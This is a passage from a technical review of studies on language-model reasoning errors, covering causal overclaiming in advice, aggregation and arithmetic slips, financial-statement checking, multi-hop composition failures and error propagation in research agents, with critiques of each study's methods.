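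### Causal caution in practical advice

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied causal claims directly, again in free prose. The study used four models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Okumura defines *causal caution* by three elements in an answer: acknowledging that the evidence is insufficient to establish a cause, naming specific obstacles such as a common cause or reverse causation, and proposing further checks, such as an experiment.

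The experiment used six scenarios about companies adopting AI, all with evidence too weak to show that AI had caused an improvement. Each scenario had two versions. The academic version contained the figures and a question about whether they showed causation. The practical version was a request for business advice, such as how to present a proposal to the board. Each model answered each version ten times.

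Claude Opus 4.7 then graded every answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation. This threshold is less strict than the definition, since an answer could meet it without proposing a further check.

In a second experiment, Okumura gave the models the practical requests again and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The first answers showed about as little caution as before, with 7% to 18% passing. The last column gives the results after the follow-up.

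| Cautious answers (%) | Academic question | Practical request | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

So these models can identify the usual problems with causal claims when asked to. It is less clear how often they ignore those problems otherwise, because the two versions differed in more than their purpose. Okumura's methods section describes the statistical content as identical, but the full prompts in the appendix show that five of the six practical requests leave out the data, which the appendix explains was intentional. In one of them, the user says only that their company would like to adopt AI agents and asks where to start. An answer that lists first steps has not drawn a bad conclusion from an association, because the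 request didn't contain an association.

The exception is a scenario about a consulting firm whose consultants wrote reports 40% faster after it introduced AI. The practical request for this scenario repeats the figure and asks how the company should judge whether to do the same. Three of the models were cautious in all ten of their answers, and Gemini was cautious in four. Across the other five scenarios, only 1 of the 200 answers was cautious. Okumura attributes the difference to the open wording of the question, since the other requests assumed a course of action. Including the data in the request could explain the difference equally well, and a fair test would give the same figures in both versions.

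The evidence for the follow-up sentence has a similar gap. All six scenarios called for doubt, so a model that always suggested a common cause would have had a perfect score. The experiment didn't test whether the sentence would also make models doubt a well-supported causal claim. The sentence also mentions causal relationships, so it helps only a user who already suspects that causation is the problem. The prompts were all in Japanese, and Okumura checked only 50 of the grades by hand, all for practical answers by Claude Opus 4.7.

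Okumura offers much the same explanation for these findings as Peters and Chin-Yee offer for theirs. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a confident, useful answer to a hedged one. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

### Drugs that do nothing

Other researchers give models the data and ask questions with known answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adapts a test that psychologists use on people. A model reads a list of 20 to 100 patients showing who took a medicine and who recovered, then rates the medicine from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

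In every list, the medicine made no difference. For example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The *contingency* between the pill and recovery is the recovery rate with the pill minus the rate without it. Here it is 40% − 40% = 0, so patients did just as well without the pill. Someone who thinks only about the 40 patients who took the pill and got better may still be impressed by it.

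The researchers gave 1,000 such lists to three models from 2024. The median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never gave a rating of 0, while Claude gave one 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. Ratings were no lower for invented medicines than for familiar ones such as paracetamol, so they didn't simply reflect what the models had learned about which drugs work.

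These ratings don't reliably measure the strength of a belief. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the two recovery rates before answering. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid the ends of a scale, and here the only correct answer was at one end. The experiment included no medicines that worked, so we don't know whether the models would have rated those higher. If they had, the ratings would at least have tracked the evidence, even though those for ineffective medicines were too high.

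A smaller test by Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. They asked eight models, none from the newest generation, whether research supported each of 17 causal claims about conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and 6 unsupported. Most models accepted all 11 supported claims, but every model also accepted at least 3 of the 6 unsupported ones.

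### CausalPitfalls

Du and colleagues built CausalPitfalls, a broader set of questions about data. It covers 15 challenges, including common causes, selection bias, the direction of cause and effect, and whether a finding holds in another population. Each challenge has five datasets and five versions of its question. The easiest version names the common cause and tells the model to adjust for it, and the hardest gives no hints.

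One challenge is Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when the data are divided into groups. For example, patients who take a drug might recover more often overall than those who don't, but less often among both the young and the old. Age is the common cause because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. To get full marks, a model has to find the pattern within the age groups and explain that the overall figure is misleading.

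Ten models, none newer than 2025, answered the questions in two ways. They either read the raw data directly or wrote a program to analyse it and then interpreted the results. GPT-4o graded the answers. Its grades differed from those of three statistics students by 11% of the available marks on average. These are some of the scores, as percentages of full marks:

| Model | Common causes and selection, raw data | Same, with code | All challenges, raw data | Same, with code |
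|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.4 | 62.0 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.1 | 37.2 | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 7.7 |

Code helped the stronger models most with common causes and selection, where much of the work is calculating rates for the right groups. Mistral 7B, a small model, often wrote programs that failed.

Hints mattered even more. Without code, o4-mini scored 60.7% on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest. Some of that drop may come from how answers were marked, because only the easy questions specify what to report. But the hard versions are closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot whether the buses worked are unlikely to mention the speed limit.

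Du and colleagues also gave three models data on a drink that was either good or bad for health, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two cases out of four, which is no better than chance. Four cases are very few, but the result suggests that a model may sometimes judge a causal claim by how plausible it sounds, even when it has the data.

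### A checker that compares causes

If an answer states a causal claim explicitly, a program could try to compare it with the causal claims in a source. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025), in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, built one that distinguishes whether one event causes, prevents, enables or is intended to cause another.

The program first extracts these relations from the claim and the evidence separately. It then identifies which events in the two texts are similar in meaning, and a language model or a classifier trained on common-sense examples determines how the remaining events relate. Finally, a set of rules produces a verdict. In one example, the claim is that match-fixing ended a sumo wrestler's career, and the evidence is that he had to retire after an investigation found him guilty. The program infers that the match-fixing caused the investigation,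 which caused the retirement, so the match-fixing ended his career.

This depends on the assumption that causation is *transitive*, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Rebboud and colleagues adopt this assumption but note that philosophers dispute it. It holds for the wrestler but fails in other cases. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused her to duck, and ducking caused her to survive, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder caused her to survive.

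General claims raise another difficulty, because one cause can have opposing effects. For example, the night buses might cause 5 extra injuries a year by encouraging more people to go out late, but prevent 15 by persuading some drunk drivers to leave their cars at home. If the program followed only the chain through late nights, it would conclude that the buses cause injuries, although on balance they prevent 10 a year.

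A second rule in the program makes this worse. It treats "A causes B" and "A prevents B" as a contradiction, although both are true of the buses by different paths. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue over time, and the evidence is that daily *low-intensity* exercise prevents *chronic* fatigue. The program counts the claim as refuted, but hard exercise could tire people out while gentle exercise does them good.

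The program had an F1 score of 0.50 on 60 claims that the researchers picked because the rules ought to apply to them. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 from reading just each claim and its evidence, though it may have seen some of the examples in training. The program's advantage is that it shows the chain of causes behind a verdict, so a person can find the weak step.

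The program would be little use for the night buses. The evidence is a start date and two injury counts, with no causal relation to extract. The right verdict is that the evidence is insufficient, but the program cannot return that verdict, so the researchers left cases with that label out of their tests.

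## Why can a total be wrong when every figure is right?

The mistake in claiming that 20% of residents ride the night buses was averaging 30% and 10% at all. The arithmetic is correct, and the claim is not about causes.

A *slip* is a mistake in carrying out a calculation, such as dividing 7,000 by 50,000 and getting 16%. An *aggregation error* is a correct calculation that combines figures in the wrong way. Both turn true numbers into a false one. Anyone with a calculator can find a slip, but finding an aggregation error requires knowing what the result is supposed to measure.

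### The bus figure in full

The correct figure is 14%, because 3,000 of the north's 10,000 residents ride and 4,000 of the south's 40,000 do, which makes 7,000 of the town's 50,000. The north has a fifth of the residents and the south has four fifths, so weighting each district's rate by its share of the population gives the same result, (0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 14%. The chatbot in effect weighted the districts equally, which works only if they are the same size or have the same rate.

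If the north had 40,000 residents and the south 10,000, there would be 12,000 + 1,000 = 13,000 riders, or 26% of the town. The two percentages and their simple average would be the same as before. The percentages alone show only that the town's rate is between 10% and 30%.

### Double counting, mixed years and percentage points

Double counting is another common error in totals. Suppose the company reports that 5,000 residents ride on weekdays and 4,000 ride at weekends. Adding these gives 9,000 riders, or 18% of the town. But 2,000 people ride on both, and the sum counts them twice. The correct number is 5,000 + 4,000 − 2,000 = 7,000, which is 14% again.

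Combining figures from different years can also cause errors. If the town had 40,000 residents ten years ago, dividing this year's 7,000 riders by that figure gives 17.5%. Mixed units can cause much larger errors, because one table may report money in thousands and the next in millions.

Percentage points and percentages are easy to confuse. If the share of residents who ride rises from 10% to 14%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or 40%. Saying it "rose by 4%" would mean it rose only to 10.4%.

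### Everyday calculations

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five chatbots 500 practical questions on subjects such as savings, health and physics. They used the free versions available in October 2025 and compared each reply with the result from Omni Calculator, a calculator website. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

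They also sorted the wrong answers by type:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% | Gives a body mass index of 31.874 as 31.8, not 31.9 |
| Calculation | 33.4% | Gives the odds in a lottery as 1 in 401,397, not 1 in 520,521 |
| Wrong formula | 13.4% | Gives the area of a six-pointed star as 21.65 cm², not 129.9 cm² |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% | Assumes that a six-week-old puppy has a quarter of its adult weight |
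| Wrong parameters | 4.7% | Applies a circuit's total current to each of its seven lights |

About two thirds of the errors were therefore slips or rounding. The last three rows, about 30% of the errors, come closest to aggregation errors. In the circuit example, the total current was 5 milliamps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 took this as the current through each light and so used a total of 35 milliamps. It correctly multiplied 35 by the voltage across the resistor and got 294 milliwatts instead of 42.

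The line between slips and wrong sums is less clear than the table suggests. In one question, a 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month, earns 7% a year and wants to know the total at 67. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. The paper attributes the gap to a miscalculation of growth on the $40,000, but that explains only $48 of the more than $46,000. Adding $6,000 at the end of each year gives the reference answer to the cent, and adding it at the start of each year gives Grok's, though neither matches saving every month. Grok seems to have done a different sum, and we can't tell from the question which one is right.

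The scores also reflect strict marking, since an answer had to match every digit the calculator displayed. DeepSeek got no credit for a bank balance that was off by $1.82 in $53,892.27. Many of these errors would make no difference to a reader's conclusion. Most of the authors work for Omni Calculator, which has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. They also left out the most trivial questions.

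### Calculations from company accounts

Long reports usually take their numbers from tables, and a writer has to find the right cells before doing any arithmetic. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on this using the annual reports of large American companies. They removed a number from a sentence and asked a model to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences.

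They distinguish four kinds of problem. A lookup needs one cell. A comparative calculation compares one measure across periods or categories, as in revenue growth. A bivariate calculation combines two measures, such as profit and revenue, and a multivariate one takes several steps or uses at least three measures. In a pilot study, financial experts judged 300 numbers possible to restore, of which 212 were lookups, 58 comparative, 22 bivariate and 8 multivariate.

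FAITH found that leading models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had high overall accuracy but were still wrong 10–20% of the time on multi-step calculations. Smaller open models often scored near zero on multivariate calculations. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) attributes the near-zero scores to the top models instead, which contradicts FAITH.

The way Zhang and colleagues classify problems may make the results look better than they are. Each model labels the kind of calculation it used, and each problem gets the most common label among the models that got the number right. A problem that every model gets wrong has no label, so the rates for each kind of calculation may leave out the hardest problems.

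### Finding errors that are already there

Panda's own experiment asks models to check accounts that someone else wrote. It uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. Panda kept one clean set for each company and made other versions with a single number wrong, sometimes by as little as 0.5%. The main comparison covers fourteen models, 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones. Every model received a checklist of relationships to test, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

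| Checker | Altered sets caught | False alarms on clean sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

A model that flags everything catches every error, so the detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rates. Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean sets, and seven flagged all of them.

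Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was correct in 39 of them. For example, the model added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated current assets of $35.0 billion. But the simplified statement it was given left out other current assets worth $16.8 billion. The model made an aggregation error itself by treating the listed items as the only ones.

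The checklist may have encouraged this, because it included simplified subtotals. Panda wrote an alternative prompt that warns models about missing items, but did not use it to compare the models. The figures show how the models behaved with one prompt, and the models could do much better with another.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended partly on how the altered numbers were written. The accounts were mostly in whole millions or thousands, but some of the altered numbers had decimals, such as $534.66 million in place of $532 million, so a reader could spot them without doing any arithmetic. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79.0% of the errors, still with no false alarms. Because there were only 43 clean sets, the model's true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 8%.

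### Recomputing the figure

A program can redo the arithmetic in an answer. A person or a model first extracts the input figures and the operation, then runs the calculation in code and compares the result with the number in the answer. Here is how that works for the night buses:

| Statement in the answer | Calculation in code | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 of 50,000 residents ride, which is 16% | 7,000 ÷ 50,000 | 14% | Reject |
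| The rates are 30% and 10%, so 20% of residents ride | (30% + 10%) ÷ 2 | 20% | Accept |
| The rates are 30% and 10%, so 20% of residents ride | (30% × 10,000 + 10% × 40,000) ÷ 50,000 | 14% | Reject |

The check catches the slip in the first row. It misses the error in the second because the program repeats the answer's operation without testing whether it was the right one. In Toulmin's terms, that operation is the warrant. The third row requires the checker to work out independently which calculation the question calls for.

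In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) used recomputation as the test for an "arithmetic or aggregation mistake", one of 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Their example is an answer that reports a 200% increase in an error rate when the correct figure is 20%. They had GPT-5 look for all 16 failures in 3,073 records of open models diagnosing faults in cloud software, and described numerical mistakes as rare in every condition.

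This may not carry over to other kinds of answer. Diagnosing a fault mostly means tracing which component affected which, so the models probably had few sums to do. The label also combines slips with aggregation errors and applies only when the mistake affects the interpretation. If GPT-5 repeated a model's choice of operation, it would have missed errors like the one in the second row.

One way to supply the right operation is to write it down in advance. Panda also tested a program with no language model, which checks 15 relationships that should hold in any of the accounts. It raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. It found every mismatch between statements but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years, because its rules covered few of those comparisons. When Panda extended the list to 30 relationships, the program caught every error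 but also rejected every set of accounts without errors. Its arithmetic was correct, but some of the new rules treated a part as the whole, for example by expecting spending on equipment to equal all the cash that a company invested.

Another way is to have a second model judge the choice of operation. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking mortgage documents at a Canadian bank. For each numerical rule, a model writes a formula and a program calculates the result. A second model then compares the formula with the rule. If they don't match, the first model tries again, with the rejected formula as an example of what to avoid.

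They tested the system on about 1,000 documents, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For the harder of two groups of arithmetic checks, 7% of the results didn't match the experts' answers, compared with 56% without the calculation stage. For the simpler group, the rates were 5% and 10%. They removed the code and the second model together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The stage made almost no difference for rules that needed several steps of logic, where about 28% of results were wrong with it and 29% without it.

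The second model also had an easier task than a checker of chatbot answers would have, because the bank's experts had already written the rules and the model only had to check whether a formula matched a given rule. Nobody has written a rule for whether the night buses have been a success, so a checker would have to infer from the question that "residents" means everyone in the town, and therefore that the populations matter.

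## Why do chains of true statements lead to false answers?

A writer can look up the four numbers behind the town's ridership figure in any order, but other answers require one fact before the writer can look up the next. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of finding when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. You first have to learn that John Boyne wrote it, and then that Boyne was born in 1971. A *hop* is a step from one piece of information to the next, and a *multi-hop* answer uses the result of one fact to look up another. Boyne is the *linking entity*, which both facts mention.

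### Four ways a chain breaks

Two true statements can use the same name for different things. Suppose a company called Northline runs the night buses, and a newspaper reports that Northline went bankrupt in 2019. If the newspaper meant a shipping firm with the same name, it doesn't follow that the bus company went bankrupt. The biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley has the same fault, which D-FActScore can detect.

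The claim that the night buses won a safety award rests on a different error, which logicians call the fallacy of division. It assumes that what is true of a whole, here the company, is also true of a part, here one of its services. There is no confusion of names, since the company that won the award does run the buses, and the dates fit, since the buses were already running in 2024.

Some facts about a company also apply to its services. If the company has to stop all its vehicles on Christmas Day, the night buses don't run that day. But a company with 900 employees doesn't necessarily have 900 people working on its night buses. A company's award may or may not apply to a particular service. This one was for the trams, so the answer should have said that the night buses' operator won a safety award for its trams.

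A chain can also join facts that hold at different times. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks goes from a product to its maker and then to the maker's chief executive. For the NES-101, a games console, the expected answers are Nintendo and Shuntaro Furukawa. Furukawa is correct if the question is who runs Nintendo now, but the console came out in 1993 and he took over in 2018, so it would be wrong to say he launched it.

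Finally, an answer can skip a hop. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) gives the example question "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" One document says Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, and another says Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah. An answer that stopped after the first document would rely on a true statement but wrongly name Krishna Shah, who is Dambar Shah's son.

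### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedia subjects. The models often failed to combine facts that they could recall separately. The researchers measured this failure with the *compositionality gap*, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both sub-questions correctly. For example, if a model knows both facts for 60 out of 100 questions but gets 15 of those 60 wrong, the gap is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. The other 40 questions don't count because the model was missing at least one fact.

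Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each. One task was about books and their authors. The others were naming the capital of the country that contains a given park, doing simple sums, and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
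| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Both had smaller gaps than the ordinary models they were compared with, though o4-mini may also differ from GPT-4o in other ways. Increasing model size narrowed the gap by less and less, and the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

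The marking may have exaggerated the gap. An answer had to match the expected one exactly, but a word can have several opposites. A model could give one when asked for the opposite in English and another when asked for it in Spanish, and be marked wrong although both were right. The models are also old, so we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is in the best current ones.

Training seems to explain part of the problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model trained on artificial biographies correctly answered 97% of questions that needed one fact, but almost none that required combining two facts when it had to answer without writing out the steps. Training on combined facts helped it answer new questions about the people in those facts, but not about anyone else.

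Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the layers of small models they had trained on made-up facts. The early layers correctly identified the entity linking the two facts. The later layers could use it to find the second fact only if that fact had also served as a second hop in training. Otherwise, the later layers had learned only to output an answer that the early layers had already found, so the model answered the two-hop question incorrectly.

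These experiments are only partly relevant to long answers, because a model that has already written "Northline runs the night buses" can take the name from that text when it writes the next sentence, instead of working it out internally.

### Joining facts the model already knows

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could combine facts they reliably knew. The models were allowed up to four sentences of reasoning. Most questions were about the order of historical events. A question counted only if the model gave each date consistently under several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly.

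Three open models scored 88% to 90% on knowledge of the individual facts. But on the counted questions about two events far apart in time, Qwen3-8B got none wrong, Qwen2.5-7B got 12% wrong and DeepHermes-3 got 47% wrong. All three did badly with four or more events. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 70% wrong with four and 81% wrong with eight.

When Qwen3-8B could reason for up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) before answering, it corrected 70% to 75% of its earlier failures. It then failed 19% to 29% of the time at every length from four to eight events.

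These questions are not quite chains, because a model can recall the dates of four events in any order before sorting them. Some of the marking is also wrong. One question asks what happened between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War, and the answer key gives the French Revolution, which came before both. Another asks for something between Sputnik 1 and the moon landing. The key gives the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a model that named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was marked wrong, although that also fits. When one author rechecked 225 verdicts, the marking model had accepted only slightly more than half of the answers that the author accepted. The true failure rates are therefore probably lower than reported.

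The same doubts apply to their breakdown of 251 failures from two related sets of questions. They attributed 88 to confusion over the order of events or the limits of a time period. In 25, the model lost track of an intermediate result, and in 10 it attached a fact to the wrong thing. Another 70 were formatting or scoring problems.

In a smaller test, Yu and colleagues put all the facts in the prompt, which is closer to how a model writes a report from sources. The questions were about invented families, places and numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of 165 cases, then got most of those 36 wrong when it had to combine the answers. The paper reports a failure rate of 88.9%, but its results for each kind of question add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

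A program can sometimes combine the facts instead of the model. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, used multiple-choice questions whose options join two answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". For example, "a marker and chalk" is a wrong answer to a question about what to use on a whiteboard, because only the marker works. They had a model judge each item separately and a program apply the logic. On one set of questions, this raised the class-averaged F1 score from 48.3 to 77.0. For "neither/nor", it rose from 13.9 to 76.8. The program could apply the right rule because the options stated it, but a long answer rarely states how its facts are supposed to combine.

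### Where longer chains go wrong

Yadav and colleagues had annotators examine 1,080 answers to multi-hop questions from six models released in 2025 or earlier. The annotators compared the documents each model used with the ones it needed. One category was for answers that took only correct steps but skipped a hop, like the one that names Dambar Shah's son. But unnecessary hops were the most persistent fault.

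Questions with more hops were much harder for the smallest Llama-based model, an 8-billion-parameter version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its reasoning was fully correct on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was steadier, but 45% of its answers to four-hop questions included irrelevant steps before or among the necessary ones.

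An irrelevant step wastes time but doesn't necessarily lead to a false conclusion. The study also has no separate count of invalid links between true facts. Its category for partly correct routes covers steps with the wrong document, entity or relation, so it mixes invalid links with factual mistakes.

### Sound steps from a false fact

A chain can also fail because one of its facts is false, as in the comparison of Texas and California. An answer might wrongly state that a company called Redline runs the night buses, and then give Redline's 300 employees as the operator's staff. PARC, a method that records the premises of each step, classifies this as an accumulation error.

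One way to tell the two faults apart is to correct the false fact and follow the same steps again. Replacing Redline with Northline and looking up Northline's staff gives the right number, so the reasoning was sound. The argument about the safety award has no false fact to replace, so only a change to the conclusion will fix it.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain that went wrong at the first step. The question begins with a picture of an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Its titanium frame leads to two aircraft that also used titanium, and one of these leads to a flight simulator, a museum and finally a word on someone's shirt in a video. One system mistook the phone for a Samsung, so it pursued the wrong processor, aircraft and museum. Its later guesses about the Smithsonian Institution, which belongs in the correct chain, did not correct the error.

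### Failure and dependency depth

Mr.LHDR is a set of 102 such questions for systems that research a topic on the web. For each question, it lists the conclusions needed to reach the answer, about 12 on average, and shows which ones depend on which. A conclusion that depends on no other has a *dependency depth* of 0. Every other conclusion is one level deeper than the deepest conclusion it directly depends on, so one that depends on conclusions at depths 2 and 5 has a depth of 6.

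Guo and colleagues then divided the levels of each question into thirds and looked at 30,775 verdicts on 25 systems. The failure rate was 48.8% in the first third, 55.3% in the middle third and 69.3% in the last. The rate rose in the same way in all four groups of systems, from models without search to dedicated research agents.

This is what we would expect if errors carried forward. Suppose each conclusion in a single chain has a 95% chance of being right if everything before it is right, and no chance otherwise. The twelfth conclusion will be right only 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). But Guo and colleagues warn that their result does not show that earlier failures caused later ones. Depth doesn't even show the order in which a system tried things. The deeper conclusions might simply be harder to find.

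The judge saw only the submitted response, and a conclusion counted as failed if the response didn't state it correctly. A system that stopped halfway, or gave a short answer without explaining it, would therefore fail many of the deeper conclusions without writing anything false.

The main results suggest that responses omitted some of the missing conclusions rather than stating them incorrectly. GPT-5.5 scored highest on final answers, with 43.1% correct, but only 34.3% of its responses gave both the right answer and every necessary conclusion. On average, it correctly stated 73.6% of the conclusions for a question, or 70.3% when a conclusion counted only if the response also stated everything it depended on.

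### Errors that spread through a research agent's work

To see whether an earlier error affected later work, we need to see the work as well as the final response. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed what six research agents did from the planning steps, searches and summaries that their websites displayed. They sorted the failures into four kinds, whose initials spell PING:

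- *Propagation* means that a later action builds on earlier false or unsupported content.
- *Intent* errors misread the user's request or ignore part of it.
- *Noise-induced* errors neglect useful evidence that the agent has already found.
- *Grounding* errors are claims that the evidence doesn't support, or that cite the wrong document.

If an agent wrongly noted that the night buses began in 2021 and then searched for injury counts from 2020 and 2022, it would commit a propagation error. The search makes sense for that date, but the date is wrong.

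The rates have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared across columns:

| Agent | Propagation, % of planned actions | Intent, % of requirements ignored | Noise, % of worst possible score | Grounding, % of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.14 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 22.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.58 | 4.2 | 31.5 | 22.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.21 | 18.4 | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | 1.76 | 10.5 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
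| Grok | not visible | not visible | 48.1 | 27.7 |
| Salesforce | 0.92 | 28.5 | 9.9 | 32.0 |

Propagation was rare even though Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 questions to provoke errors. Two other agents had made many errors on 75 of them, and the other 25 had no answer. The rates may be even lower in ordinary use. But the propagation score covers only planned actions, so it misses errors such as a false date that went into the report without affecting a search.

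None of the four kinds of error is specific to invalid inferences between true facts. An agent that wrote "the night buses won a safety award" would probably get a grounding error, just as it would if it had invented the award.

Zhan and colleagues also traced later errors to the earlier ones that seemed to cause them, this time including claims as well as actions. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work. They conclude that agents need to correct errors early, which seems sensible. But the figure doesn't show that early errors are inherently more likely to spread, because they have more subsequent work to affect.

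## How common are these errors in real reports, and do readers notice them?

Several teams have counted the faults in the work of research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. None of the counts below isolates conclusions that don't follow from true facts. "Reasoning" failures usually include bad planning and misread instructions, and "unsupported" statements include invented facts.

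*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of research reports into three kinds: overlooking conflicts between sources, making claims that the evidence doesn't support, and drifting from the task. The unsupported claims include both bad conclusions and invented facts, as do the grounding errors that Zhan and colleagues counted.

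Comparing an agent's conclusions with those of experts doesn't show how often the agent makes invalid inferences. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of about 9,200 health questions from Cochrane reviews, which gather and appraise the research on a medical question. When the researchers blocked access to the reviews, the best agent had an F1 score of only 0.337. That score doesn't distinguish between missing important trials and drawing the wrong conclusion from them. The labels are also uncertain. Two experts judged whether a review supported, contradicted or did not support each claim, and they agreed 69.1% of the time.

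### A thousand research reports

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, examined about 1,000 reports that commercial and open systems wrote in response to 100 detailed briefs on subjects such as finance, health and engineering. Five language models read the records and proposed names for the failures they found. Three experts then labelled samples of 24 or 54 records and discussed their disagreements. This process produced DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure.

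DEFT puts 28.14% of all failures under "reasoning", but this is not the share of invalid inferences. The category covers misunderstanding the request (10.55%), shallow analysis (11.09%), analysis that is too narrow (0.90%) and sticking to a plan that isn't working (5.60%). In one example, a user asked for a ranking of the top ten research groups in quantum networks, and the agent explained how to make such a ranking but named no groups. This is a serious failure, but not an invalid inference, because the agent drew no conclusion from its facts.

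Inference errors are more likely to appear in other parts of the list:

| Category | Share of failures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient analytical rigor | 4.31% | Overconfident conclusions, but also vague wording and missing practical details |
| Information integration failure | 2.91% | Contradictions, faulty logic and unsubstantiated claims in work that combines several sources |
| Information handling deficiency | 2.26% | Failure to extract or use important information from the sources |

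The paper's examples show that the sum of the first two figures, 7.22% of failures, can't be treated as an upper limit on inference errors. Its example of an integration failure is a false claim rather than an invalid inference: a report said it covered more than 25 tablet devices but listed specifications for only 14.

The clearest inference error among the examples is listed under information handling instead. An agent was estimating the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which electric trains draw current. It assumed that metro trains need new strips about six times a year, but took this figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It also cited a 2023 paper about unusual wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but didn't use it to work out a replacement rate. The 2017 figure may be correct for high-speed trains, but metro trains don't necessarily wear out their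 strips at the same rate.

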